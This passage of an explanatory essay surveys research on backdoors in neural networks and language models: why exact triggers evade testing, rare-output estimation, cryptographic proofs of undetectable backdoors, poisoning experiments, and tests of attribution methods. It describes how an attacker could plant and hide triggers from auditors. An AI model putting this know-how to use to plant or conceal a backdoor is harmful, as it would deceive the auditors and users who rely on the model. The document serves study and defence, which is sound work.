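Choosing inputs helps much less with an exact trigger. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 candidates. If the trigger works only in one position, each prompt tests one candidate, and a tester running a thousand prompts a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. If the trigger works anywhere in the prompt, a prompt of 1,000 tokens tests up to 998 candidates at once, but trying them all would still take about 125 billion prompts.

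The tester also cannot work towards the trigger step by step. Changing one of three tokens in an ordinary prompt gives 149,997 new prompts, but none of the answers to them will reveal the trigger unless the original prompt already had two of the tokens right. Each failed prompt rules out only the candidates it contains. No choice of prompts can avoid this if all the candidates are equally likely and a wrong one has no effect.

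Random testing also misses effects that are much more common. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 random prompts is 1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^100,000, or just under 10 per cent. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 3 million prompts. In a service that handles a billion prompts a day, it would occur about a thousand times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces an unwanted output, even when that probability is low. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and use it to predict the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of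 ten of the true value. The method relies on the highest probabilities rising predictably as the number of prompts grows. A trigger that works only in its exact form could break that pattern, because prompts without it might not show a raised probability.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

White-box methods can estimate the probability of rare outputs better than random sampling, at least on small models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on models with one, two and four layers. They generated random prompts by fixed recipes, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each recipe. They then chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion,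 and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution altered to make the target more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the target appears exactly when one position holds a certain token, which happens once in 50,000 prompts. If the altered distribution puts the token there half the time, the token is 25,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so each hit counts for 1/25,000. Half the samples are hits, so the average is 1/50,000, the correct value.

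Wu and Hilton used the weights to choose the distortion, computing gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the target's score. One version treated each position separately, while another changed one token at a time in a guided random walk to account for combinations. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. They suggest this is probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

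Wu and Hilton also tried a method that, unlike importance sampling, doesn't have to find prompts that produce the target. It records the model's internal activity just before the output layer, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

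In some cases only an approach of this second kind could work, because inputs that produce the output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the code's probability, 1 in 2^256.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt and returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six stages, with one sample in ten surviving each stage. At each stage, the method discards the low-scoring samples, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly.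 It then multiplies the survival rates to estimate the event's probability. The samples are points in the space of the model's internal activity rather than text, because points in that space can be moved by small amounts.

This method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, and overestimating may be preferable in a safety audit. But both methods extrapolate from the model's activity on ordinary prompts, and a planted trigger may produce very different activity.

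Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to make such estimates without even running the network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to approximate the distribution for each layer in turn. With the same amount of computation as N random samples, its error was sometimes under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. But it works only for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Training can create more complicated patterns that the approximation leaves out, and the Center has not yet extended the method to them. In *Competing with sampling*, the Center also concedes that across all possible networks it can only hope to match random sampling.

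These gains are small compared with the number of possible triggers. In random text, three given tokens in a row have a probability of 8 × 10^(−15) at any one position, less than 1/100,000 of the probability of the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's tests. Even with a hundredfold improvement on sampling, a tester would still need as much computation as a trillion runs. An attacker who knows the trigger can simply type it, so its low probability in random text offers no protection.

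### When part of a trigger has an effect

Gradients and guided searches work best when part of a combination has some effect on its own. Suppose each correct token in the three-token trigger slightly raises the score of the unwanted output, and the tester can see that score. They can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best one and move on to the next, which takes 150,000 runs. If nothing changes until all three tokens are right, the tester may have to try all 1.25 × 10^14 combinations, more than 800 million times as many runs, even though both triggers are equally rare in random text.

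Influential inputs are hard to find from behaviour when their effect is both rare and conjunctive, meaning that it appears only when several inputs have the right values at the same time. Neither rarity nor interaction is enough alone. The ten inputs in the parity example interact as strongly as possible, but anyone who can flip them finds them at once, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. An attacker who wants to hide a trigger would want its parts to have no visible effect on their own, even to someone who can compute gradients from the weights.

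## Proofs that an influential input can be hidden, and where they stop

A trigger whose parts have no effect on their own can stay hidden from anyone who can only query the network. Hiding a trigger from someone who also has the weights is harder, as the twenty-switch network showed. Cryptographers have proved that a trigger can be hidden even from someone with the weights in some networks, but their proofs rely on unproved assumptions and don't cover every way of planting a backdoor.

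### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only query

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. This backdoor is more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase because the change can differ for each application.

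Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They proved that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is undetectable to a tester with black-box access, whatever the network's size or architecture. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate.

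The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing other people's altered applications wouldn't help someone find another such input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

Part of this guarantee holds even against an auditor who has the weights. The auditor might well notice a backdoor of this kind, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it, but still could not efficiently find an input that activates it. Recovering a trigger can therefore be infeasible even when detecting the backdoor is easy. This kind of backdoor satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because its owner could publish every weight without giving away a trigger, as long as the key stayed secret.

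### Hiding it from someone who has the weights

White-box undetectability is a stronger property. It means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two networks apart, even given the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, one using cosine activations and the other ReLU. In both, the training procedure picks the hidden layer's weights at random and then adjusts only the output layer.

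The dishonest trainer follows this procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with proof that the company had run the agreed procedure on the agreed data, the bank would be exposed unless it also controlled the source of randomness.

The result also limits what an auditor can certify. Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose answers never change when an input is altered slightly. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can supply a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even though every input to it can be altered slightly to flip the answer.

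These white-box backdoors have weaknesses that the signature-based kind lacks. Anyone who sees one original input next to its altered version learns the key and can alter any other input. Most engineers also go on to train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive that. They proved that any network has an equivalent of similar size that further training by gradient descent doesn't change, so the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

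A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the classifier's answers. If the noise is much larger than the secret alteration, the alteration stops working. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor for a larger alteration.

### Networks that even unlimited computing power can't tell apart

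Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a form of undetectability that doesn't depend on the tester's computing power. Their theorem covers networks with any number of layers that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m. Its entries come from a bell curve, and training leaves them unchanged.
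- The remaining layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances, so that nearby points stay near each other and distant points stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. This distance measures how well the best possible test could tell them apart. For example, with a million inputs compressed to 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.01. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, someone given all the weights of a network that was equally likely to be honest or backdoored could guess which it was correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time.

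Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that this bound is nearly the best possible. The squares of the first-layer weights tend to have a slightly smaller sum in a backdoored network than in a clean one, and a test based on that sum gains an advantage of about √(m/n). The guarantee is therefore weak when the first layer compresses its input only a little. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the first layer turns 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57. They leave the exact distance for networks of this size to future work.

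In this theorem, the key holder makes a large change to an input that has almost no effect on the output, so the network maps two distinct inputs unusually close together. An ordinary trigger is usually the opposite, a small change with a large effect. The demonstration network turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. The key holder can alter a picture of an ankle boot so that its list is much closer to the original's than another boot's list is. In a system that compares faces or documents this way, the key holder could make two different things look like a match.

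Each altered pixel would move the output if it changed alone, but together the changes almost cancel. Anyone with the weights can read off exactly how each pixel affects the first layer, which only multiplies and adds. But it is hard to find a combination of whole-number changes whose effects cancel, much as in the subset-sum problem. An honestly trained network of this kind also has pairs of inputs that differ by such a combination, and under the same assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. So the dishonest trainer knows one such combination in advance, but doesn't make the network any harder to search.

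#### How much the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest distance an efficient attacker without the key can achieve between the outputs of two distinct inputs, divided by the largest distance the key holder ever gets between the outputs of an input and its altered version. A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner an advantage.

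For n inputs compressed to m numbers, the theorem guarantees a strength of roughly 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the amount the later layers distort distances. Before accounting for that distortion, compressing 10,000 inputs to 200 numbers gives a strength of about 800 billion. These networks use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. At a common setting, the distortion from each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100.

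In small tests with 100 inputs, using the key gave a distance of around 10^(−10) in the first layer's output, while the best results of three general-purpose search methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.36. That is a strength of around a billion, more than the strength proved in the theorem. The statistical guarantee does not cover a backdoor this strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect it.

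They criticize the 2022 paper for not asking whether someone without the key could do as well as the key holder. They report that the strength of the cosine construction is below 1, so someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over someone without the key.

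Most networks in use don't meet the three constraints. Ordinary ReLU doesn't preserve distances, an image classifier usually compresses its result to a short list of labels, and a language model's first layer is normally trained. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends to language models, but even the honest models in it must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two 2026 papers that cover more practical image classifiers but offer weaker guarantees.

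### The assumptions, and the lattice results of November 2026

A backdoor's owner needs problems that are reliably hard, and P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee any, so these proofs use stronger assumptions:

| Result | Networks | What the defender can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any | detect the backdoor by querying, or find a trigger even with the weights | one-way functions exist |
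| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine | one hidden layer, random features | detect the backdoor from the weights | worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | one hidden layer, random features | detect the backdoor from the weights | planted clique is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, under three constraints | detect the backdoor reliably from the weights | none |
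| Bogdanov and colleagues | the same | find two inputs with nearly equal outputs | worst-case lattice problems are hard |

The planted clique problem is to find a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the standard lattice problem is to find a short step between grid points when the grid is described only by long steps. In hundreds of dimensions, every known method is too slow. Lattice problems attract cryptographers because proofs connect random instances to the hardest ones. For example, anyone who could detect the cosine backdoor could find approximately shortest steps in arbitrary lattices.

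On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices, unlike generic ones, have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The new algorithm exploits that structure, but its advantage appears only in lattices far larger than those in current encryption standards.

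The backdoor proofs assume that no efficient method works on every lattice, and a method that needs the special structure doesn't contradict that. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography that uses unstructured lattices. So these results don't undermine the assumptions behind the backdoor proofs, and may support them.

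CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that satisfiability with three variables per rule, the puzzle inside the rule-checking network, takes exponential time in the worst case. Its refutation means that these puzzles are somewhat easier than most theorists had believed. However, CIRG describes the resulting lattice attacks as only slightly faster than exponential, and the NP-hardness results depend only on the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP.

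### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or the network itself. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such an attacker can't get the same kind of protection.

Suppose an attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels examples by this rule and trains a model on them, and the resulting model misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone can then predict whether a new input is a trigger by running the model and seeing whether it misbehaves, so the training procedure has learned the rule. If the model fails to misbehave on 5 per cent of triggers and misbehaves on 2 per cent of other inputs, these predictions are wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

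This lemma leaves two cases. If a rule is easy enough for a model to learn from the poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by rerunning the attacker's procedure. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker's training also fails to learn it, so the backdoor doesn't work. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

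The lemma doesn't contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues or Bogdanov and colleagues, because their attackers use other methods. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. The dichotomy is therefore more reassuring about strangers who plant text on the web than about a company that trains and sells the whole model. A buyer may not be able to tell which method the seller used, since tampered random numbers can look exactly like untampered ones.

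#### What the defender already has to know

Kaneko assumes that the defender has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. For a backdoor that responds to one fixed phrase, this assumption nearly solves the problem by itself, because the defender could see that a few triggered prompts all contain "Quartz ledger:". The result is more useful for a rule with countless triggers, such as a writing style, because blocking known triggers one at a time would never be enough.

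Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't automatically provide such examples. An attacker can make them hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare. In practice, the examples would come from attempts to provoke misbehaviour or from investigations after an incident.

#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, took the remainder after division by 1,024 and checked whether that was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to misbehave on triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the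 same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, were:

| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 58 | 57 | 51 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 76 | 49 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |

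The other three models followed the same pattern. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't secure by cryptographic standards. Gradient descent fails to learn it for much the same reason that it fails to learn parity. The experiment shows only that attacker and defender fail together when both train this way.

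The second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear in the same prompt. For each number of strings, Kaneko compared how many examples the attacker and defender needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy. The typical numbers were either equal or one step apart on a scale that rose from 30 to 10,000 examples, roughly tripling at each step.

Kaneko also tried a defender who didn't start with labelled triggers. This defender used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to find likely trigger strings from the backdoored model, and took the labels from the model's own behaviour. The triggers were conjunctive, meaning that all their strings had to appear together. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed, and with ten, most did. Kaneko attributes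 the extra difficulty to obtaining good examples, since the defender's training was the same with or without the true labels.

In a third experiment, the defender also matched three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' average accuracies were 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's were 84, 80 and 88.

### Recognizing a trigger when someone uses it

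A defender who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognize it on arrival. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function from some class, such as all networks of a certain size, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
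4. The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it first could exploit that choice. For example, if the functions each answer "yes" on exactly one input, the attacker could start with the one that answers "yes" on the trigger, then switch to one that answers "yes" on another input. The second function would look just as ordinary as the first, so the defender would have no evidence of the switch.

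With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the argument of Christiano and colleagues limits the defender's error rate to at most about 1.5 per cent.

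The defender wins by learning a fresh copy of the function. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, learns a new function from the answers and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. If the backdoor affects few enough inputs, the random sample probably contains none of them, and the new function tends to give the answer that the original function, without the backdoor, would have given. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output. This defence relies on the trigger being rare, which is also what makes the trigger hard to find by random testing.

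The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists for every class of functions that has an efficient learning algorithm. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Because ReLU networks can imitate any logical circuit gate by gate, the same limit applies to them. Even a defender who has all the weights and is examining the trigger itself may be unable to recognize it. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use.

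Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues showed that when inputs are uniformly random, the defender can run the tree once and reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. A leaf that comes after 30 questions receives about one random input in a billion, so an unaltered tree with 1,000 leaves would send fewer than one input in a million that deep. Any change that affects only very rare inputs must involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The original is unlikely to send a random trigger to a deep leaf, so the altered tree probably does, and the defender will reject the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions whose answers stay constant over whole regions of inputs.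 They leave open whether any efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers.

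## Experiments on whether attribution methods find the inputs that matter

A defender often already has the input that caused trouble, such as a prompt from an incident log or a misclassified X-ray, and wants to know which parts of it drove the output. Many attribution methods can score those parts quickly, even on large networks. Checking the scores is harder, because nobody has the right answers for an ordinary trained network. Much of the best evidence comes from networks that researchers built so that they would know which parts of the input matter.

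### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, but it can be zero for an input that matters. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

*Integrated gradients*, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance:

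IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the line has length 2, so x gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

For Shapley values, suppose the inputs switch one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

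φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. There are 2^(n−1) such sets, so for large networks the popular method SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them.

These scores can be the same for two functions that respond differently when one input is switched off. Suppose both inputs are on and the baseline is both off. For "x₁ AND x₂", the first input to switch on changes nothing and the second changes the output from 0 to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. For "x₁ OR x₂", the first input to switch on changes the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each again gets 1/2. But switching off one input changes the output of AND to 0 and leaves the output of OR at 1. Integrated gradients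 also gives each input 1/2 for both functions if they are built from ReLU neurons. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it does not address interactions between inputs.

The methods can also disagree. For the input 1100 to the four-input network from the first section, with an all-zeros baseline, integrated gradients assigns 2.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, while their Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to the network's score of 3.

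Supporters of these methods often justify them by axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have. The 2017 paper claimed that only integrated gradients satisfies its axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a certain class of methods. But a method can be the only one to satisfy a set of axioms and still not give users the information they want.

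### An impossibility theorem

Users usually want to know how the output would change if an input changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist may ask whether a watermark affects the model's diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions.

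The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the network's output minus the network's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks do.

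Three functions of a single input x illustrate the argument. Each is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so any complete method must give x a score of 1.

| Function | Score at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1/2 | output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | no change |
| 2x − 3ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 | output falls |

Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model in the family has that behaviour and receives that score.

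They define "no better than guessing" in terms of worst cases. Suppose a rule uses an input's score to decide whether to flag it as important, and flags it at least 90 per cent of the time for every model in which the input matters. Then there is also a model in which the input doesn't matter and the rule still flags it at least 90 per cent of the time. Ignoring the scores and flagging inputs at random 90 per cent of the time would work as well. Users therefore need some further knowledge about the network before they can rely on the scores. The scores could still be useful on some networks, or even on a typical one, because the theorem covers only the worst case.

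The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by at least 1 per cent. By their formula, five random trials have about a 92 per cent chance of detecting such an effect and never give a false alarm. They estimate that a similar guarantee for ten pixels that may interact takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

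They also tested the methods on ordinary trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They measured the true effect of an input by moving it up and down by 10 per cent of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, both at finding which direction of change would raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where the task was to judge individual pixels, every method did about as well as guessing.

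### Randomizing the weights

An older test checks whether an attribution method responds to the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the attribution map, a picture in which bright pixels have high scores. If the randomized network's map looks like the original network's map, the map can't be explaining what the original network learned.

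Plain gradients changed, as they should, when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed even when every layer was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a network. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once.

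Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. A method that outputs random noise does very well on it, because each noise map is unrelated to the last. The researchers also found that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after the randomization. In their own test, which blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

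The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A map that never changes is still a warning sign, but a map can still be wrong in other ways even if it passes.

### Planting a feature that the network must use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested attribution methods on images where they knew which feature mattered. They collected photographs of similar-looking birds and assigned each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered every photograph that had the first label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a network that is right more than 95 per cent of the time must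 be relying on it.

Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached that accuracy. A perfect map would put nearly all of its score inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, putting an average of 69 per cent there. The regions covered 40 per cent of the image, so a random map would have put 40 per cent there. The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when its absence was the clue. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help finding subtle ones.

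Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others, then trained a text classifier that was right more than 97 per cent of the time. The classifier used attention, which weights the words before combining them, and people often treat these weights as a measure of each word's importance. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words but received only 8.6 per cent of the attention. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real investigation, developers train a model that is sure to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

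An attribution method can also highlight a feature that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a small text tag in the image and others to ignore it. They showed tagged images to both kinds of network and compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for two random images.

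| Method | Bone-age X-rays, network uses tag | Bone-age X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog photographs, network uses tag | Dog photographs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.) On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal one slightly more when the network ignored the tag. Some of this similarity may come from dark areas the maps share, but an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the network used it.

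The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. The median fell only to 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, even if they had been warned about such signals. The only group that rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2, had been warned and given TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names.

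*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with backdoors, under conditions that favoured the methods. The researchers trained the classifiers to give a particular wrong label whenever a small picture, such as a smiley face, appeared in the image. They gave each method images that already contained this trigger and measured how well its attribution map matched the trigger's location. Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat an edge detector. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, so it needs neither gradients nor weights. It works well for a compact trigger of about the right size, but is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of several features.

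### Language models

Experiments with planted features in text have given similar results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained two older kinds of text classifier on data with planted words that gave away the answer. Some of the most popular attribution settings did poorly at finding even simple planted clues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on one of the two classifiers.

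Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained the language model GPT-2 to judge whether each review was positive. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Together they appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of the training data, but accuracy still fell by 33 percentage points, from 77 per cent, when the name was associated with the wrong answer. By swapping internal activity between reviews with different names, the researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that move information between words. They needed this knowledge of how the model processed the names to design an attribution method that works back from those heads to the words. They report that the method detects such shortcuts effectively.

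Most tests on larger language models plant nothing and instead delete the words with the highest scores to check that the output changes, or keep only those words to check that it stays the same. Zhou and colleagues note that deletion can mislead when a network computes an OR function. When either of two inputs is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so an input that the network uses appears irrelevant. Deleting a fact from a document can similarly have little effect when a language model has already learned that fact. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deletion had limited effects for every method it tested, because the models could produce plausible text from memory.

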